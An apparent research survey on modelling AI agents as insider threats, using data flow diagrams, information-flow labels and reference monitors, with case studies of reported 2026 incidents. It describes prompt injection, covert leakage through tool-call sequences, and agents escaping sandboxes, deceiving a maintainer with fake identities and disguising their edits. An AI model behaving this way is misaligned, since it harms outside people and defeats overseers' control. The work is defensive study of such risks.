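In this method, every external entity, process and data store is a node. Labels record properties of nodes and data, such as "off premises" for a server or "personal" for a customer's address. Arrows attach to a node at its input and output pins, and each output pin has rules that turn incoming labels into outgoing ones. A *forward* rule combines the labels from the inputs and passes them on. A *set* rule adds or removes a label if a logical condition holds. An encryption step would forward the label "personal" and add "encrypted".

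The team then writes constraints. In Boltz and colleagues' example, an online shop's personal data must never reach an off-premises node unless it is encrypted. The program checks a constraint in four steps:

1. It finds the sinks, which are nodes with no outgoing arrows or with an output whose labels don't depend on any input.
2. It works backward from each sink to the sources. Where several arrows enter the same pin, it treats them as alternative routes and makes a separate copy of the graph for each.
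3. It turns each graph around and calculates the labels at every node from those at the nodes before it.
4. It reports every node where a forbidden combination arrives.

The second step can miss violations involving AI models, because they read all their inputs together. Suppose a team forbids data that is both confidential and untrusted from reaching outgoing email, because an outsider might be trying to extract a secret. If a confidential file and an untrusted web page enter the model through one pin, the program checks their routes separately and finds that neither breaks the constraint. The analyst has to give each input its own pin so that the labels combine.

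Boltz and colleagues tested the program on eight systems from earlier research. It found all 42 violations and reported no false ones, but the violations were all in two of the systems, with 32 in a travel planner and 10 in the other. The researchers had described the systems in Palladio, a language for software architecture, so the test did not cover data flow diagrams drawn by hand.

*xDECAF* (Arp, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's successor, for which there is more evidence from diagrams. A constraint in xDECAF can require that data flows, always flows, never flows or does not always flow to a destination. The tool comes with 26 example models of 7 to 923 nodes and analyzes the most complex of them within a minute. Its developers also ran it on 132 diagrams from a dataset of open-source applications. It gave the expected result for 115, and they traced the 17 discrepancies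 to faults in the dataset's hand-made diagrams.

The calculation therefore seems reliable, but about one in eight diagrams contained a mistake, even though specialists had prepared them. These figures also don't measure recall in the sense of the earlier studies, because the program can detect a threat only if the team has written a constraint that the threat would violate.

### What a model does to the labels

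Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control. It usually involves two properties: secrecy, which limits who may read the data, and integrity, which is how far the system can trust it. If higher numbers mean more secret and more trustworthy, the rule for a model that might be hijacked is

output integrity = min(*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ), output secrecy = max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ),

where *I* and *S* are the levels of everything the model reads, including its memory.

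The integrity half expresses NCC Group's principle that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted source. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use the same minimum and represent secrecy as a list of permitted readers, which can only shrink as data is combined. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* applies the labels of the whole conversation history to each model response, because its tracking can't identify which messages influenced the response.

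A misaligned model's output should have the lowest integrity level, however trustworthy the inputs, because the problem is in the model itself. The secrecy rule stays the same, since the model can't reveal data it never received. Any secrets in its training data would count as an input.

This misalignment rule is an inference, and none of the papers discussed here states it for a data flow diagram. Some of them come close:

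- *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, always treats the output of one model as untrusted or hides it, but it trusts a second model that directs the work.
- *Trident* treats anything an agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted when a new task begins, so that an attacker's earlier influence can't return as trusted data.
- According to *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a code analysis tool called TaintP2X traces values that a model generates toward sensitive operations.

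Both rules are easy to write in xDECAF. For the hijacking rule, the model's node forwards all labels, so "untrusted" spreads from any input to the output. For the misalignment rule, the node also adds "untrusted" to every output. It still needs to forward the other labels, because otherwise the labels that mark secrets would stop at the model.

### A chain in which every input is trusted

In this constructed example, an online shop uses a model to set a limit on its total monthly refunds. The model reads only internal sources. Integrity and secrecy are each rated from 0 to 2, and the refund tool's settings accept only data with integrity 2, at any level of secrecy.

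| Step | Integrity, hijacking rule | Integrity, misalignment rule | Secrecy, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Written refund policy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory, with a director's note about a planned merger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit proposed by the model | min(2, 2, 2) = 2 | 0 | max(1, 0, 2) = 2 |
| Code that forwards the limit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Arrival at the refund tool's settings | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

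The hijacking rule raises no alarm because no outsider can influence the model, but the misalignment rule raises one because nothing between the model and the settings checks the number. The secrecy column shows why memory matters. The director's note raises the limit's secrecy from 1 to 2, so both rules would raise an alarm if the shop published the limit on its website.

If the model also writes a note to memory, the note has integrity 0 under the misalignment rule. Any other model that reads the note will then produce output with integrity 0, even under the hijacking rule. The calculation still ends despite the loop through memory. Combining data can only make labels more restrictive, as Kravchenko and colleagues prove for their own labels, so the labels eventually stop changing. With three levels of each property, a label can change at most four times.

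For the shop's support agent, the two rules give the same result because customers' messages already reduce the model's output to the lowest level. The misalignment rule adds alarms only where a model's inputs are clean.

The same distinction arises in a formal test for prompt injection in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026). The test compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. If two runs of the agent have the same trusted inputs but behave differently, the reference must be able to reproduce both behaviors.

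An agent that pays both Bob and a stranger called Mallory, whatever the invoice contains, passes this test because its behavior never varies. Dongol calls this "a bug, not a vulnerability", which is reasonable for a test of what an attacker can change. But a misaligned model that always misbehaved in the same way would also pass, while one that misbehaved at random could fail. Dongol also defines a stricter test in which the reference must reproduce every run, and the agent that always pays Mallory fails it. Dongol considers this second test too strict for judging prompt injection, but it is closer to what an operator who suspects the model needs.

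### Which checks can raise integrity again

Endorsement means deliberately treating some untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, usually after a check. If nothing could raise the integrity of data in this way, every alarm would be permanent and no model could affect anything important. Whether an endorsement is justified depends on what the check rules out.

Suppose the shop's policy sets the monthly refund limit at 2% of sales, and sales were $500,000. Code that calculates $10,000 from the sales figures and rejects any other number fully restores integrity, but it also makes the model unnecessary. A looser check might accept anything from $8,000 to $12,000. A hostile model could then choose $12,000 every month, so the shop should endorse the number only if it would be content with any value in the range. *Trident* similarly accepts an untrusted payment amount from an invoice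 if it is under a cap.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* lets a policy endorse answers that can carry little information, such as a yes or no from a model that has read untrusted text. This works well against hijacking, because an attacker can't fit new instructions into one bit. It helps less against a misaligned model when the yes or no is itself the important decision, such as whether to stop a dangerous machine.

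Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system. An agent can read untrusted material in a disposable copy of its session, and the copy may return only values from a fixed set. But a malicious copy can "select an allowed false value", so operators have to decide separately whether to trust the answer.

Their system also allows a person or another model to approve an action that fails a check. Each approval covers one exact command and leaves the data's labels unchanged. This limits the harm from a bad approval, but avoiding one still depends on the reviewer's judgment.

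Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how well people and an AI classifier reviewed the same commands. During a coding study, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

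The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the gap is large. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may do better with fewer, more substantial decisions, though plans may also be wrong more often.

The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. It also reads what the suspect model wrote, so its approval gets the lowest integrity under both rules. Adding a reviewing model can make harm less likely, but it doesn't justify raising the integrity label on the diagram. A fixed rule's result doesn't depend on how persuasive a request is or how many requests came before it. But a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw, so a reviewing model is still useful for odd requests that satisfy every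 fixed rule.

### The case for treating agent security as a systems problem

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and other institutions, generalizes this preference for fixed rules. It argues that developers should treat AI models the way an operating system treats programs, which can request anything but do only what the system allows. A reference monitor outside the model would check each action against an explicit policy. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* similarly advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its responses.

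This approach drops the assumption that the code is trusted. It is meant to block prohibited actions whether they come from an attacker, a mistake or misaligned objectives. It allows for the possibility that the model is already misaligned, without assuming so. The model might also attack the monitor itself, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests.

They base the approach on five established security principles and classify eleven real attacks on agents by the principles each one violated:

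| Principle | Meaning | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted components | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data cannot reach untrusted places | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 |

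The counts are approximate because the researchers' longer descriptions of some attacks list more principles. In one attack, a prompt hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out using "ping", a command that tests network connections. Claude Code required human approval for many network commands, but not for "ping". Secrecy labels would have caught the leak only if the diagram had an arrow from "ping" to the outside world, so the program can miss leaks when the diagram is incomplete.

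All eleven attacks had an outside attacker, so they don't show how well the principles would work against a misaligned model. The paper is also less consistent on labels than on permissions. It excludes the model from the trusted components, but it follows the hijacking rule and gives the model's output the combined labels of the inputs. In the refund-limit example, this would let the model's number through unless a separate restriction on the settings stopped it.

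*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team can enforce secrecy outside the model. Its threat model covers prompt injection and misaligned or malicious models. Instead of calling tools directly, the agent writes short Scala programs, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. Secret data is kept in a wrapper that accepts only computations without side effects, so the compiler rejects a program that tries to write a secret to a public file. If the agent prints the data, it sees only asterisks.

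Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each went through 131 trials with hostile user requests or injected instructions. With the wrapper on, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The models still completed 99.2% and 90% of the tasks, respectively, with the wrapper on. The trials did not include a model trained to be hostile, but the compiler's check does not depend on why the model wrote the program.

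### Difficulties the researchers admit

The position paper leaves several problems open. An ordinary phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent receives new tasks in everyday language that someone or something has to turn into precise rules. A phrase such as "do not share sensitive data" has no exact meaning until somebody defines "sensitive". Having a language model write the rules reintroduces an unreliable component, and the researchers concede that any automatic check of whether the rules match the instructions will also be uncertain.

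A policy can also depend on facts that the monitor can't observe. An operating system can block a program from writing to a file, but it can't detect whether the write approves a refund.

Because a model mixes everything it reads, its output soon carries the label of every input, and the labels no longer distinguish one output from another. Some researchers call this label explosion and suggest measuring how much each input influenced the output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) takes a similar approach, reconstructing influence from records of an agent's past runs. On 400 test scenarios, its method detected flows of untrusted data substantially better than an earlier label-based system. Measuring influence could reduce false alarms about hijacking, but it would not help with misalignment, where the harmful influence may not come from any input.

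Strict rules also block legitimate work, such as following instructions in a software manual from the web. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test episodes, but their system's task performance ranged from 64% to 91%. Some tasks might have failed even without the protection.

A more basic objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around any monitor. The researchers reply that when agents escaped confinement in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, the developers had applied the principles incompletely, for example by leaving an indirect route to the internet. This is a good reason to fix such routes, but it is a weaker defense of the general approach, because people can explain any escape afterward as incomplete application. In practice, the approach depends on teams finding every route before the model does, which the researchers agree is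 difficult.

### What labels cannot express, and what they cost

Labels describe where data came from and where it may go, but not whether a decision was good. If the refund tool accepts any amount up to $500, a label can't distinguish a deserved $400 refund from an undeserved one. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates *data flow integrity*, which concerns the origin of the data in a tool call, from *judgment integrity*, which requires every decision to follow from objectives aligned with the user's. An agent that reviews a scientific paper could use only permitted data and still give a dishonest verdict. Odersky and colleagues likewise don't claim that their compiler guarantees correct results.

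Labels can fail even at protecting secrets, because a model can convey information through its choice of actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a system that blocks direct flows of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. With eight harmless tools available, each call could convey three bits, so a hostile model could leak a 128-bit key in 43 calls. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the model reads a secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

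Labeling also takes work. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of reusable code, which they describe as a one-time effort, plus a few hundred lines for each customer service area they tested, such as airline bookings. Dongol notes that an agent's behavior changes with each task, so a team using endorsements would have to write new ones each time. *SPA* (2026) warns that when every tool has its own detailed policy, the system's security depends on all of them being correct and complete.

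Kravchenko and colleagues let a team start with partial labels. An unlabeled tool produces data marked "unknown", which can move through the system until it reaches a check that needs the missing label. If no approved method can supply the label, the system blocks the action. The team can therefore label the most important tools first without assuming that the rest are safe.

Arp and colleagues mention current research that uses language models to derive diagrams, labels and constraints from written requirements. This could save much of the work. But a model that also runs inside the system shouldn't label itself, so a person should set the rule for each model's node and the constraints on the most powerful tools.

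## Testing the diagrams against incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents attacked or misused real systems several times without an outside attacker directing them. These incidents are a rough test of whether a data flow diagram would have warned the operators. An incident can occur when the diagram omits the harmful flow, when it shows the flow but the analysts trust whatever uses it, or when the analysts identify the threat and accept it.

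| Incident | Was the harmful flow on the diagram? | Would ordinary STRIDE have named the threat? | Would treating the model as an attacker have named it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, with its risk accepted | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude on real websites | Yes, but trusted | In part | Yes, in general terms |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | No | Only by a lucky question | Only if someone checked the real connections |

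These verdicts are based on diagrams reconstructed from published accounts, not on the organizations' own threat models. Hindsight makes any method look better in such a test, because someone who knows the outcome can find the arrow in the diagram that led to it.

### Mythos 5 and the open internet: a threat accepted

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

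In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened so they could download tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. A threat model of the commercial product, which has those filters, would therefore have described a different system.

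A team could have drawn a diagram of the test showing the model, the code that runs it, the sandbox, the simulated network, the internet and a log. The diagram would also have needed a loop for the model's notes, because on long tasks the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary.

| Flow | Ordinary question | Question with the model as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to sandbox | Could a downloaded tool contain malicious code? | Could the model fetch tools to use against others? |
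| Sandbox to internet | Could test data leak out? | Whom could the model attack or deceive? |
| Sandbox to simulated network | Could someone interfere with the test? | Could the model cheat on the challenge? |
| Model to summary and back | Could someone alter the summary? | Could the model write something false that steers its later work? |

The harmful flow is in the second row, so this diagram would have shown it. Each harmful action also fits a STRIDE category: fake identities are spoofing, malicious code is tampering, and disguising the earlier activity is repudiation. But the victims were outside the system, and Microsoft's table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so it doesn't lead the analyst to check whether the system might tamper with somebody else's software.

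An analyst who replaced the model with an attacker would have found the threat almost at once, since an attacker with an internet connection can attack strangers. But finding it might not have changed anything. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had not anticipated that agents would use the connection against people, and it might have accepted that risk too if it had. It had not told the agents to avoid such actions, because models with alignment training had not clearly needed such instructions.

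The last row of the table also matters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the causes, found that the model's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. The model then continued working from that summary. An analyst who asked only whether an outsider could alter the summary would have missed this.

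### Claude on real websites: a flow drawn but trusted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data the owner had restricted, and bypassed limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It left out the names of the organizations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's assessment of severity without that information.

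In the diagram for such an agent, the model sends a command to the web tool, the tool sends a request to a website, and the website returns a page. Every page requires an outgoing request, which can submit a form or carry a command. A hasty team might leave out that request and draw only the arrow for the returning page, because it thinks of browsing as reading.

With both arrows drawn, ordinary STRIDE would probably have caught one of the four behaviors. The web tool is a process, so the analyst has to consider elevation of privilege and might ask whether anything could make the tool exceed its limits. But the analyst would most likely blame a hostile web page and might recommend screening pages for hidden instructions. That wouldn't stop a model that gets around the limits on its own.

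Treating the model as an attacker leads the team to ask more broadly what someone could do with a tool that sends requests to any website. The answers include all four behaviors, but only in general terms. To prevent the misuse of a sensitive form, the team would still have to know which forms are sensitive and what each site's owner permits, and the diagram doesn't contain that information.

"Trusted" is the most likely description of this failure, because the agents had web access for ordinary work. If Anthropic's staff had considered these actions beforehand and judged them tolerable, the case would be another accepted threat.

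### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a missing flow

The third incident involved agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally with some model-level safeguards disabled. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The agents were pursuing evaluation tasks, and no outside attacker directed them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates OpenAI's disclosure to July 21, a week before AISI discovered its own incident.

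The agents worked in separate sandboxes that shared a service that supplied software packages. This service gave the agents wider network access than OpenAI had intended and let supposedly isolated runs communicate. The position paper's account is brief, but Järviniemi and colleagues cite two records closer to the incident, both from August 2026: OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations.

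A diagram of the intended design would have shown packages flowing from the service to each sandbox, and no flow from any sandbox to the internet. It would have omitted both harmful flows, which went from the service to the outside world on the agents' behalf and from one run to another through the service.

An analyst using STRIDE examines each element in the diagram, so the method can't identify threats to a data flow that is missing from it. STRIDE might still have helped indirectly. Because the service holds packages, the analyst would have considered tampering and might have asked who could write to the service. A thorough answer would have included the agents.

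Replacing the model with an attacker has the same limitation if the analyst only follows the arrows on the diagram. OpenAI had already put the agents in sandboxes, which suggests that it did not fully trust them. The diagram needed to list everything a sandbox could actually contact and what each recipient could do with a request. Imagining an attacker may encourage a team to make that list, but making it requires examining the running system.

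Merging similar elements, a practice called reduction, would have made the problem harder to see. If 50 identical sandboxes share one writable service, the service connects 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of runs, but the reduced diagram shows one sandbox and no pairs.

A similar channel appeared in the UK test. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left there. AISI's diagram could have shown GitHub as part of the internet and still omitted this channel, because any site that two runs can both write to and read from is also a data store they share.

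A diagram can also lack a flow because somebody misconfigured the system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems from a third party's test environment. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Any analyst working from the design documents would have left that connection off the diagram. Trying to reach an outside address from the test environment would have revealed it.

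### How much hindsight helps the attacker's view

The results support treating the model as an attacker, but the test was easy to pass, because a method that assumes the worst about every connection will turn out to have covered most incidents. The warning that an agent with internet access could attack strangers, for example, applied equally to the 112 runs in the UK test in which no agent did so. Nobody has counted how many other threats a team would have had to consider, so the cases provide no evidence about how precise the method is or how much work it takes.

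The sample is also biased toward harm that is easy to notice. AISI discovered its incident because its security staff noticed unusual traffic, which an agent doing deliberately poor work would not produce. According to iTnews, AISI then searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behavior, which suggests it thought there might have been earlier incidents.

Researchers could run a fairer comparison by giving groups of analysts the design documents for several systems, some of which later had incidents the analysts don't know about. Counting every threat each group lists would show whether analysts who take the attacker's view find more real problems or only produce more warnings.

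### Whether evaluation can detect an insider model

Chu's claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat covers only misaligned models that pass every test. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of test runs, then *n* independent runs will reveal the behavior at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, so *q* was about 0.21, and ten runs would have revealed the behavior about 90% of the time.

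The UK incident is imperfect evidence that testing before deployment works, because Mythos 5 had been deployed since June and AISI discovered the behavior only after it had affected real people. A later experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues is more relevant. They gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge. None of the actions reached the real internet.

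| Model | Samples | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
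| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A developer could run such a test before release, and this one would easily have exposed Mythos 5. But the researchers designed it after the incident, so they knew what to look for.

The low rates are harder to interpret. With no attempts in 300 independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The samples for Opus 5.5 repeated the same 100 scenarios, so they are less informative than 300 independent samples. The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as reasons not to attack, so it might attack when the obstacles are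 smaller.

Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its samples that the tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, even in a simulation.

In another experiment, the researchers took the summary from the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. An evaluation that relied on asking the model about right and wrong would have missed this problem.

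Chu is therefore right on one point, that passing an evaluation doesn't establish that a model is safe. Chu concludes that operators should rely more on continuous monitoring after deployment, but monitoring can fail for related reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions seem justified. In the UK test, general monitoring of network traffic raised the alarm, and it did not depend on the model's explanation.

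### Whether intent matters, or only access and effect

An analyst can list what a model could do without knowing its intent. The maintainer would have received the same malicious code from a hijacked, misaligned or confused model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Intent matters when the team chooses safeguards. If Mythos 5 had only mistaken real people for simulated ones, better information should have stopped it, but the 16 additions to the summary did not. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The instruction helped a great deal, but with that failure rate it can't replace a closed connection. It might work better in the operator's or user's prompt, where such an instruction would normally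 appear.

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the behavior to "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

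The researchers suspect that training rewarded the models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, but they had no detailed information about it. Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, also ran the simulations and classified the results, which is a known weakness in automated threat analysis.

If the explanation is right, the difficulty of the task affects the risk. In some of the UK runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the error was not the whole cause. An analyst who looks only at access would give an easy task and an impossible one the same rating if the agent had the same tools for both.

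The explanation also affects how much operators should trust a model's own account of its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues say OpenAI has reported that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. That traffic was real work, so a model's statement that its target is simulated is not a good reason to dismiss what it did.
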